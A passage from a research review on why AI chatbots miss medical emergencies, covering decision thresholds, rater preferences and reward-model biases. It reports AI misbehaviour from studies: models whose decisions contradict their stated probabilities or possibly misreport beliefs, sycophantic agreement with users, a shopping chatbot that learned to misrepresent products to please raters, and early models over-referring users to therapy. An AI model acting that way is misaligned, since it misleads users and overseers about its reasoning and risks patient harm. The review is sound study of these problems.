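| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning | Barely moved, and stayed weighted toward safety |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at every setting | Moved in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes |

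Giving the model the threshold itself, such as "at least 0.09" for a ratio of ten, produced similar results. These prompts were more technical than what a worried user would write. They included a numerical cost for each error, a statement that the model had training in decision analysis, and an instruction to minimise expected cost. The experiment shows that a developer or hospital can move many models' thresholds with a carefully written instruction, but not that a user could do so by asking a chatbot to be careful.

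An earlier test outside medicine, reported in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), was less encouraging. Models could answer a hard question or abstain, and the prompt set a penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 made little difference to how often they abstained. The task and models differ too much from those in the triage experiment to say why the results diverge, but telling a model the penalty for an error does not always change what it does.

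Another option is to leave the decision to a fixed rule outside the model. For a chosen cost ratio R, Yamin and colleagues searched for the threshold on each model's stated probabilities that gave the lowest total cost against the physicians' judgements. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so the best threshold can differ between models and from the textbook value of 1/(1 + R). A threshold chosen this way compensates for poor calibration as long as the model ranks cases well by risk and the relationship between stated and actual risk stays stable. But the researchers chose and scored each threshold on the same cases, so their figures show the best result available in hindsight, and a hospital would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

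### ChatGPT Health and its stand-in

Yamin and colleagues could not rerun ChatGPT Health, because the version originally tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt or safeguards, so they used GPT-5-mini instead. The log kept by Ramaswamy and colleagues lists GPT-5-mini with reasoning as the model behind ChatGPT Health, and its decisions matched the product's published decisions more often than those of any other model tested. ChatGPT Health had never given a probability that the patient needed emergency care, so Yamin and colleagues could not fit a threshold to its decisions. Instead, they plotted the product's two error rates on the graph of GPT-5-mini's ROC curve.

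ChatGPT Health's point fell below the curve. At the same false-alarm rate, applying a threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more emergencies. Changing a system's threshold only moves it along its own curve, so a high threshold cannot explain this part of the shortfall. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have followed one consistent rule.

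A rough calculation suggests that the shortfall is large. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, uses two standard formulas from signal detection theory to separate recognition from the threshold. If H is the share of emergencies caught, F is the false-alarm rate and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

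A higher d′ means better recognition, and a positive c means reluctance to escalate. ChatGPT Health's rates of 48% and 10% give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.7. Even the worst combination of the other models' rates, 94% and 28%, gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −0.5. By this measure, the product was more reluctant to escalate and worse at telling emergencies from other cases. The formulas assume that the evidence for both groups of cases follows normal curves of equal width. On that assumption, a system with an area under the curve of 0.95 would catch about 85% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. A high threshold would then explain only about 15 percentage points of the product's 52% miss rate. The product's errors on the patients with asthma and Bell's palsy also suggest that the threshold isn't the whole explanation, since no single threshold on a correct ranking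 could produce both.

Prompting GPT-5-mini with a ratio of five or ten raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50% without adding false alarms. Yamin and colleagues describe this as a move up the tradeoff curve, but lowering the threshold normally adds false alarms. Catching more emergencies with no more false alarms looks more like a move from below the curve toward it, which would mean that the instruction made the model's decisions more consistent as well as more cautious.

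The form of the question may also matter. ChatGPT Health had four options, and in all 33 of its misses it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. GPT-5-mini could answer only yes or no. Removing the middle option could push a model toward the emergency department even if its estimate of the risk stayed the same. GPT-5-mini's recovered defaults leaned toward safety, so ChatGPT Health's reluctance may have come from its system prompt, its safeguards or the four-way question, but we can't separate these effects with this comparison.

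All these figures are based on very few patients. The 64 emergencies are variants of four vignettes about two people, and the 512 other cases are variants of 32 vignettes. The area under the curve therefore depends on only 4 × 32 = 128 distinct comparisons. A model could rank one of the four emergencies below six of the milder vignettes, get every other comparison right, and still score 0.95. The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the variants as separate cases.

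A second analysis used all 1,248 variants from the original study, including the textbook emergencies and the cases dropped from the main analysis. Of these, 640 were emergencies, drawn from 40 vignettes. The areas under the curve for the four main models fell to between 0.88 and 0.94, and ChatGPT Health came much closer to GPT-5-mini's curve. This makes the threshold explanation look stronger, but for 28 of the 40 vignettes the physicians also accepted seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which this analysis counts as a missed emergency. A system that gave that advice would seem to have a high threshold when it had only chosen the less urgent of two acceptable answers.

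### Whether stated probabilities explain decisions

The method also assumes that a model's stated probability is close to whatever guides its decision. A model produces both the probability and the decision as text, and one need not depend on the other. Some of the same researchers tested the assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). If the stated probability contains everything about the patient's condition that the model uses to decide, then once that probability is known, the decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. They tested this with four model configurations on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

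All 16 combinations failed because the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that was missing from the stated probabilities. The gap was small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision of GPT-5 with high reasoning reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The models were also generally more likely to diagnose an illness when they gave it a higher probability, with one clear exception. Even a model that passed both tests could be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

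The later study of revealed preferences used the same four tasks and let models either make a diagnosis or defer it. Yamin and colleagues inferred from each model's decisions how much weight it gave to different outcomes. These inferred weights correctly predicted 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. When asked directly what weights they were using, the models gave answers that predicted only 24% to 58% of decisions and tended to exaggerate the weight on missed illness. A chatbot's decisions are therefore a better guide than its answers to how much weight it gives missed emergencies. Instructions about how to weigh the outcomes usually shifted the models' decisions in the intended direction, but sometimes shifted them the opposite way.

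Adding either the true probability or the model's own earlier estimate to the prompt unexpectedly changed the implied costs and made the models defer less often. A developer who has measured a chatbot's threshold therefore cannot assume it will stay the same after adding a risk score to the prompt. Random error in the stated probabilities mattered much less, as noise that shifted them by about 10% changed the typical recovered ratio by no more than 2.5%.

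*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the assumption more support, at least for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a social deduction game called Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They checked whether a single hidden number for each case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict all of the model's answers about that case. For the most capable models, this number predicted the answers well, and one stated probability supplied over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models often changed their threshold depending on whether the same choice was presented as a bet, a pair of costs or a probability cut-off. Smolin and Wilder caution that a model may not reach its decision by working out the stated probability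 and then applying a rule to it.

In the triage study, each model's decisions agreed with its recovered threshold in roughly 80% to 100% of cases. The high end is impressive, but 80% is less so, because a rule of never escalating would agree that often with a model that escalated one case in five. Agreement also gives little evidence of whether the stated probability or the decision came first. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a study of general question answering, found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If the same happens in triage, the stated probability may partly reflect a leaning toward or against escalation, and the recovered threshold would hide some of that leaning.

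### Urgency inside the model

Researchers can also look for information about urgency in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Of the 400 messages they used, 144 described a hazard such as a cardiac emergency or a dangerous drug interaction. The probe separated hazards from harmless messages with an area under the curve of 0.98. The model's own answers caught only 45% of the hazards and had a false-alarm rate of 16%.

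The probe's result is weaker evidence than it looks that the model recognised hazards and failed to act on them. The probe was trained on physicians' labels, which were closely tied to where each message came from. Physicians wrote 200 of the messages, 132 of which contained hazards, while the other 200 came from real patients and contained only 12. A probe that detected only which half a message came from would score about 0.83. Changing the model's activations directly also did little to fix its answers. The best attempt corrected 24% of the missed hazards but turned 6% of the correct detections into misses.

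Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, probed three small open models on the 60 original triage vignettes. While the models read the vignette, a probe could identify the cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer, with areas under the curve of 0.95 to 1.00. Just before the models answered, the area fell to about 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, about 0.8 in Gemma 3 12B, and chance in Qwen3-8B. The drop in Gemma 3 4B was not statistically significant.

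If a high threshold were the whole problem, the information about urgency should still be there when the model chooses its answer. Instead it weakens, which suggests a third possibility, that a model recognises how urgent a case is but loses some of that information before it gives advice. Lowering the threshold would not recover the lost information. The probes show only that a simple classifier can read the information, and the models may not use it. All three models are also much smaller than those behind leading chatbots.

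### What the recovered ratios say about training

The triage study finds implicit cost ratios in finished models, but it cannot show that preference training produced them. Every model had gone through its developer's full post-training, and the researchers did not compare any model with an earlier version of itself. Differences between GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5 could come from their training text, instruction tuning, preference data or reinforcement learning on other tasks.

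A threshold also depends on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares how models judge texts before and after post-training, and tests prompts designed to bias the answers one way or the other. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while the ability to tell the texts apart changed reliably in only three. Training may well influence a model's default threshold, but a ratio measured with one prompt and one reasoning setting is poor evidence of what the training data rewarded.

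To test whether preference training has an effect, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it, using the same prompts and cases. Even then, recovered ratios alone would not be enough, because preference training may distort the probabilities that a model reports, as Yamin and colleagues warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. For example, a well-calibrated model might escalate when the probability of an emergency exceeds 20%, which implies a cost ratio of four. If training taught it to report half the true probability but didn't change its decisions, the recovered threshold would drop to 10% and the ratio would rise to nine. The model would seem to weigh missed emergencies much more heavily than before, although every patient would get the same advice.

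## What human raters reward in answers about danger

If preference training makes chatbots too reassuring, one likely cause is that raters prefer reassuring answers. A fairly simple experiment could test this by showing raters messages about symptoms, half of them describing real emergencies. Each message would come with two replies of the same length and tone, one telling the user to wait and the other telling them to seek urgent help. As with a model, the share of emergencies for which raters chose the urgent reply would be their sensitivity, and the share of other cases for which they chose it would be their false-alarm rate. Raters with rates of 85% and 15% would judge well and lean neither way, while raters with rates of 60% and 4% would be about as good at telling the cases apart but would clearly prefer reassurance.

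No experiment of this kind seems to have been published in research on AI, telehealth or patient satisfaction. The closest studies change something else along with the urgency, such as how surprising the advice is or whether it comes with a prescription. Their evidence about reassurance is therefore indirect, and it is also mixed.

### Advice about chest discomfort

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) came closest to the ideal experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. They had 1,502 American adults read short fictional conversations, including one in which a person with chest discomfort asks whether to go to the emergency room. About half read advice to go immediately. The others read advice to treat acid reflux, in a case where the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants were also told that the advice came from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, but the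 wording was the same for all three.

Participants rated the urgent advice 0.48 points more credible on a five-point scale and were more inclined to say the patient should follow it, by 0.41 points on a four-point scale. The reflux advice was medically sound, so they preferred caution where it wasn't needed. This preference did not depend significantly on whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

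The researchers tested whether people trust advice that matches common sense, which is not quite the same as testing urgency. In a low-risk scenario about diet and cholesterol, advice that went against common sense scored only 0.20 points lower. If surprise alone accounts for about that much, the remaining 0.28 points of the chest-discomfort gap came from something else, which could be the higher stakes or the urgency itself. This estimate is rough because the two topics differ in other ways. The study also had no version in which the patient was having a heart attack and the advice was falsely reassuring, so it cannot show how often raters would reward a missed emergency.

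A gap of this size would be noticeable but not overwhelming in preference data. Credibility ratings in another of the study's scenarios had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If ratings here have the same spread and are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the emergency advice would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the reflux advice about 61% of the time. A reward model trained on choices split 61 to 39 would score the emergency advice about 0.45 points higher. Each participant in this study saw only one answer, so people who see both side by side might choose differently.

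In *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), Landrum says nobody knows whether people facing a real health scare would respond as her participants did. How much this matters depends on where a developer gets its ratings. Like her participants, paid raters are reading about somebody else's symptoms, so a survey may be a fair guide to their choices. But users who rate their own conversations may be frightened and may badly want to hear that they are fine.

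### Advice to rest

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, used a format closer to preference training. They showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache, and asked which chatbot's advice they would accept. In each pair, the chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same diagnosis. One followed clinical guidelines, which for the cold meant rest, fluids and paracetamol if the fever rose. The other recommended treatments that are common in India but go against the guidelines: antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

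Slightly more than half of participants (54%) chose the over-prescribing chatbot in at least two of the three comparisons. That is too close to an even split to show a general preference, although the paper's abstract says that a majority reject guideline advice. Preferences differed more clearly by education. Among participants with a degree, 64% favoured the guideline chatbot, compared with only 28% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12.

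Several participants said advice to rest did not count as care. One explained, "Action is better than doing nothing." Another asked why anyone would take time off work to be told to go home. Some thought the toddler was so young that the illness needed medicine quickly.

These answers are evidence against a simple preference for calm, but they don't show a preference for escalation either, because none of the cases was an emergency and neither chatbot told anyone to go to hospital. A prescription can also be reassuring, because it suggests that someone has taken charge of the problem. The participants disliked advice that seemed to offer them nothing, and a chatbot could avoid that impression by giving users clear things to do at home. Because preferences split by education, a developer could also get opposite majorities from the same pairs of answers by recruiting different raters.

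A short explanation made a large difference. Raghunath and colleagues showed 100 new participants a version of the guideline chatbot that added a sentence about the usual treatment, such as a note that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. This time 85% preferred the guideline chatbot. The medical advice was the same, so a rater's choice between a calm and an urgent reply may depend heavily on how well each reply explains its advice. An experiment on reassurance would have to keep the quality of the explanations equal.

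### Satisfaction with telephone triage

Surveys of patients who phone for medical advice provide another indirect test, because telephone services have long told some callers to stay at home. In Denmark, family doctors answer the phone outside office hours and decide whether a patient needs a visit. *Factors associated with low patient satisfaction in out-of-hours primary care in Denmark* (Tranberg, Vedsted and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 7,213 patients. Among those who only spoke to a doctor by phone, 8.5% were dissatisfied, compared with 6.0% of those seen in a clinic and 4.3% of those visited at home. Among phone and home contacts, dissatisfaction was also more common when the doctor had judged the problem not severe.

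Dutch patients who got only telephone advice seemed to like the person giving it more than the advice. In *Patient satisfaction with out-of-hours primary care in the Netherlands*, they gave the assistant's attitude an average score of 73 and the advice 54. Neither survey separates the effect of reassurance from other influences on satisfaction. A clinic visit includes an examination and a face-to-face conversation as well as a different judgement about urgency, and the Danish patients were also less happy when they thought they had waited too long.

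Callers' expectations may explain much of the dissatisfaction. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that satisfaction dropped when callers did not get what they hoped for, for example when they asked for a home visit and got a phone consultation. People who ring a doctor at night have often decided that they need to be seen, so reassurance could disappoint them. Someone who asks a chatbot in the hope of avoiding a trip to hospital might welcome it.

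A small Swedish survey hints that callers dislike less urgent advice mainly when they disagree with it. *Triage and patient satisfaction among callers in Swedish computer-supported telephone advice nursing* compared two groups. Eighteen callers received less urgent advice than they expected and did not fully agree with it, and their nurses had lower ratings than other nurses. Another 22 callers either received less urgent advice than they expected or disagreed with the nurse, but not both, and their nurses' ratings were no lower than usual. With so few callers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

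*Satisfaction of 30 402 callers to a medical helpline* (2019), a study of Copenhagen's emergency service, found that people calling about children under five were more often satisfied with a telephone consultation than other callers. Among all callers, satisfaction also varied with the reason for the call, the waiting time and the outcome of triage.

Some evidence suggests that reassurance attracts people. In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, 69% of respondents said that using a symptom checker was reassuring and made them less anxious about their health. Those who felt this way were more likely to use one, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.85, compared with 2.33 for people who trusted the triage advice. But the survey cannot show which came first, because people may find symptom checkers reassuring once they are used to them. A tool can also reassure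 someone by telling them clearly to see a doctor.

An answer can have a calm tone and still advise urgent action. According to *Patient Satisfaction With Telephone Nursing*, callers to a Swedish nurse line valued calm, clarity and competence. By calm they meant that the nurse stayed composed, and a composed nurse can tell a caller that they need an ambulance. Raters who reward a composed tone are therefore not necessarily rewarding advice to wait. But if most of the composed answers in the training data also advised waiting, a model could learn to prefer both the tone and the advice.

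### Accuracy, clarity and agreement

Raters can only reward the right level of urgency if they can tell which answer is right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, give reasons to doubt that lay people can. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and generated an answer to each with GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. Lay participants then read a mixture of AI and doctors' answers in three experiments of about 100 people each.

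The table gives the average results from the second experiment, in which 96 participants rated answers without knowing who had written them. All scores run from 1 to 5, except for the share judged valid.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfying | Would seek medical attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.42 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 3.56 |
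| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. That is worrying for preference training, but an inaccurate answer is not necessarily falsely reassuring. The last column shows no significant differences, so there is no sign that inaccurate answers discouraged people from seeking care. One harm that Shekar and colleagues highlight is the opposite, that people would seek care they did not need.

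The low-accuracy group also included any answer that one physician had called accurate and the other three had called "maybe" accurate, though none had called it wrong. These physicians knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and doctors' answers without that information, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been acceptable.

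Clear writing probably explains part of the result. Participants rated their understanding of the AI answers at about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the doctors' answers. Lay raters could prefer a clearly written answer that misses an emergency or raises a false alarm if they don't notice the error.

Raters also like answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human choices in general-purpose preference data from Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. People also sometimes preferred a convincing answer that endorsed a misconception to a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot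 rated agreeable answers as better and trusted them more.

Neither study is about medicine, where agreeing with users could mean either reassuring or alarming them. A chatbot that learned to agree would miss emergencies among people who play down their symptoms, such as someone who writes that their chest pain is probably indigestion. It would also raise false alarms among people who fear the worst, such as someone convinced that a headache is a brain tumour. Its average escalation threshold might barely change, but it would be worse at telling emergencies from harmless symptoms, because its advice would depend less on the symptoms and more on the user's opinion of them.

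### Ratings for harmlessness

What raters reward also depends on the question they are asked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper, describes two sets of comparisons. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers for one set, and for the other they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two.

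Some of the resulting models had learned too much from the harmlessness data and too little from the helpfulness data. They gave much the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any unhappiness with their lives. This is over-triage caused by training on human ratings. However, the paper reports it as an observation about early models and gives no rate, and advising someone to see a therapist is much milder than raising a false alarm.

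This is probably because a rater looking for harm can readily imagine how a calm reply might go wrong, while a needless referral looks harmless. A rater looking for helpfulness might find the same referral lazy or evasive. When a developer combines the two sets of data, the balance between them therefore helps set the chatbot's threshold, whether or not anyone has thought about R.

### Disagreement among experts

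Expert raters don't necessarily agree about what a good answer is, even though they should be better at spotting medical errors. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session of discussion and practice, each scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer stated the limits of what an AI can do.

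The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the answers rather than differences between raters and random error. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The coefficients ranged from 0.087 for setting limits to 0.295 for active listening. The coefficient for severity of potential harm, the factor closest to triage, was 0.186.

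The psychiatrists' disagreement was among the widest on suicide and self-harm. Their scores deviated from one another by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed slightly more about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations than about suicide or self-harm, although the paper's abstract puts those two at the top.

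In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different ideas of good care. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly lenient if it could not. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third gave high scores for setting limits only when the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2. The psychiatrist who put safety first gave the highest scores overall, so the disagreement was not simply between caution and reassurance.

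The coefficients probably understate how much raters would agree in preference training. They count a strict rater and a lenient rater as disagreeing even when both rank the answers in the same order, a difference that disappears when each rater picks the better of two answers. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement with such comparisons in a test of child safety. When two parents compared the same pair of AI answers, they chose opposite winners in 17.5% of 120 comparisons, and in another 11.7% only one of them saw a tie. Still, a psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer the same score may not have much of a preference between two of them.

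The usual remedy for disagreement is to average several ratings. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises the reliability coefficient from 0.087 to 0.22 for setting limits and from 0.186 to 0.41 for severity of harm. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 42 psychiatrists for setting limits and 18 for severity of harm. Even then, the average would only be a more stable compromise between different ideas of good care. Jafari and colleagues argue that it may not match any clinician's actual standard.

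Averaging can also hide a rater's warning. Suppose three psychiatrists score two replies to a message about suicidal thoughts. They give a calm reply 5, 5 and 1, and a more urgent reply 3, 3 and 4. The calm reply has the higher average, 3.7 to 3.3, although one of the three thinks it is dangerous. A majority vote gives the same result. But at R = 10 the escalation threshold is 1/11, so the urgent reply is the better choice if there is a one-in-three chance that the dissenter has correctly spotted an emergency. A five-point scale also limits how strongly a rater can object, since the worst score is only four points below the best.

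Random disagreement also weakens the safety signal. If careful raters choose the urgent reply to a certain kind of message nine times in ten, a reward model that fits their choices puts that reply 2.2 points ahead. If half of the labels were random, the urgent reply would win only seven times in ten, and its lead would shrink to 0.85 points. A more consistent preference for something else, such as a warm tone, could then outweigh it.

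Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement in the data and treating it as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review. They also suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before rating. Both steps still leave a choice between approaches, which physicians also face when they write scoring rubrics for medical answers.

### Ratings before the outcome

Raters normally judge an answer before anyone knows whether the patient was ill. A calm reply to the dizzy user reads the same whether they skipped a meal or are having a stroke, and so does an urgent warning. One of the psychiatrists pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Not knowing the outcome could push ratings either way, depending on whether raters picture the most likely outcome or the worst one.

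Asking later helps only if the people who were harmed can still answer. The Danish survey went out two to five days after each contact, by which time many patients would have known whether the doctor was right. But Tranberg and colleagues did not send it to 256 patients who had died, or to 377 with sensitive circumstances such as attempted suicide or terminal illness. The exclusions were reasonable, and most of the deaths probably had nothing to do with triage. A chatbot that learned from its users' ratings would have a similar but unplanned gap, because a user who went to bed with an undiagnosed stroke is unlikely to come back and rate the answer.

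Another approach is to show raters a simulated outcome before they judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a chatbot that advised shoppers, with language models playing the shoppers whose feedback trained it. When these simulated shoppers rated the advice immediately, the chatbot learned to make a product sound suitable even if it lacked a feature the shopper needed, which raised satisfaction but led to worse purchases. When they saw how the purchase would turn out before rating the advice, the chatbot became more truthful and its users made better choices. The version trained on hindsight also did better in a study with human participants.

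Medical outcomes would be much harder to simulate. A simulator can tell whether a purchase was a mistake by comparing the shopper's requirements with the product's features, but a message about dizziness fits many possible outcomes. Simulated strokes would need to be about as common as real ones among people who write such messages. If the simulated patients nearly always recovered, the chatbot would learn to reassure people, and if they collapsed too often, it would learn to send everyone to hospital.

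Even if raters could see a perfect simulation of what followed each reply, their ratings would not record how much harm each error did. Suppose 100 people send similar messages and 20 of them have an emergency. In hindsight, raters would prefer the calm reply for 80 of them and the urgent reply for 20. A reward model trained on those choices would favour the calm reply by four to one. But if a missed emergency does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm (R = 10), telling all 100 to wait causes 200 units of harm, compared with 80 for sending them all to hospital.

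## What reward models learn from those ratings

Preference data record which answer raters chose, but not why. If a calm reply about dizziness beat an urgent one, the raters may have judged the symptoms harmless, liked the tone or found the explanation clearer. The reward model learns to score answers by whatever features of the text best predict the choices, which may not be the ones the raters cared about. A feature that raters preferred only mildly, or not at all, can therefore greatly raise an answer's score.

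### How a weak pattern becomes a strong preference

Suppose raters choose calm wording over alarmed wording 55% of the time when two replies are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the calm reply scores 0.2 points higher, which accurately reflects a slight preference. But a developer who uses the reward model to pick the better of two such replies will get the calm one every time.

A reward model that recognizes emergencies poorly can learn a preference that the raters never had. Suppose the raters don't care about tone and always pick the right advice. They compare a calm reply that says to wait with an alarmed reply that says to go to hospital, and 5 of every 100 messages describe an emergency. The calm reply wins 95% of the comparisons. If the reward model cannot tell which messages are emergencies, it fits these choices best by scoring the calm reply 2.9 points higher every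 time, even when the user is having a stroke. Because each tone always came with the same advice, the data doesn't show whether the raters were choosing by tone or by advice.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how far reward models' preferences differ from people's on five features that language models tend to overdo: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites. People and four open reward models compared the two versions.

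On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the option with more of a feature (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36). Across all five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The paper calls this rate miscalibration, although it doesn't involve stated probabilities.

Jargon may be an example of how a reward model comes to favour something people dislike. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, where little else differed, people chose the version with jargon only 21% of the time, but the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. Jargon probably appeared alongside things that raters did like, such as technical detail, so the reward models learned to score the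 jargon itself more highly. They could learn to favour a calm tone in the same way if the calm answers in the training data were also the clearer ones.

Vagueness matters more for triage, because a vague answer can hide an urgent instruction. A specific reply might tell the dizzy user to call an ambulance if one arm feels weak. A vague reply might mention hydration, blood sugar, the inner ear and neurological causes, and suggest professional advice where appropriate. "Neurological causes" covers stroke, but the user would not know what to do about it.

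The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the human majority's in more than half, which is worse than chance. However, the questions were about research on language processing, and three of the paper's authors supplied the human judgements. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer also has headings, while the specific one is in prose. The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of the pairs that tested formatting, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be due to headings. Vague answers also aren't necessarily reassuring, since general advice to see a professional could over-triage a cold as easily as it could miss a stroke.

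### Confidence, agreement and positive words

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark, on general knowledge and reasoning questions. When the correct answer included an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy at scoring it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged.

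A reward model that penalises hedging doesn't necessarily favour reassurance, since "you are fine" and "call an ambulance" are both confident. But it could still cause trouble in triage. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a reply should recommend emergency care whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 9%. An honest reply will therefore often have to say that the symptoms are probably harmless but that the user should seek care anyway, and the reward model would give that reply a lower score for expressing doubt.

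The other biases are less directly related to tone. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers, but several newer ones had overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. That could lower the score of a reply that lists warning signs. The reward models also tended to favour answers that agreed with users. On questions they otherwise got right, they favoured a user's incorrect suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. In triage, the effect would depend on what the user already believed.

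Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked at emotion directly, but only in single words and word fragments. They had each of ten open reward models score every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, then measured how steeply the scores rose with a word's emotional rating. In eight of the ten, scores rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so these models separated "good" from "wonderful" more sharply than "terrible" from "bad".

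When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the reward models did not always score pleasant words higher. The slope was steeper among negative words on average, but only five of the ten models showed this pattern. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which answer is better may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. In triage, a clumsy answer and a dangerous one could then get similar low scores, but one-word replies to questions about the best and worst things in the world can't show whether they do.

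### Reward models and AI judges on medical advice

No published test seems to measure whether reward models favour waiting or escalating when tone is held constant. The closest is *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), which used 99 medical questions, each with a sound answer and a harmful one of similar length and hedging. The instructions for generating the questions called for half the harmful answers to do harm by holding back and half through a dangerous action. A similar pair from the paper's training data concerns a two-year-old who has just had her first seizure with a fever. The harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the sound one says a professional should see her that day.

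An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the sound answer higher in all 99 pairs, by an average of 36 points. Puri and Prakash note that the harmful answers were also the more reassuring ones, so this is good evidence that reassurance does not override safety in this reward model when the error is plain. But the test is like measuring sensitivity without the false-alarm rate, because none of the harmful answers sent a healthy person to hospital unnecessarily. A reward model that always favoured caution could therefore have done just as well on the questions about holding back.

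A control experiment in the same paper is more worrying. Puri and Prakash trained the reward model on 1,000 pairs in which both medical answers were sound and the politer one was marked as preferred. Before this training, politeness had little effect on the model's scores, and the politer answer scored higher in 40% of pairs. Afterwards, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 22% of the 99 medical pairs, and the sound answers' average lead fell from 36 points to 2, although nothing in the new data favoured harmful advice.

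Politeness may not be the whole cause, because the politer answers also tended to be less specific. In one pair about headaches, the politer answer left out caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes. Narrow training of any kind also moved the reward model's scores closer together, which makes mistakes more likely. Ordinary preference data are much more varied than 1,000 pairs about manners. Still, the result shows that rewarding the manner of an answer can make a reward model worse at rejecting dangerous advice.

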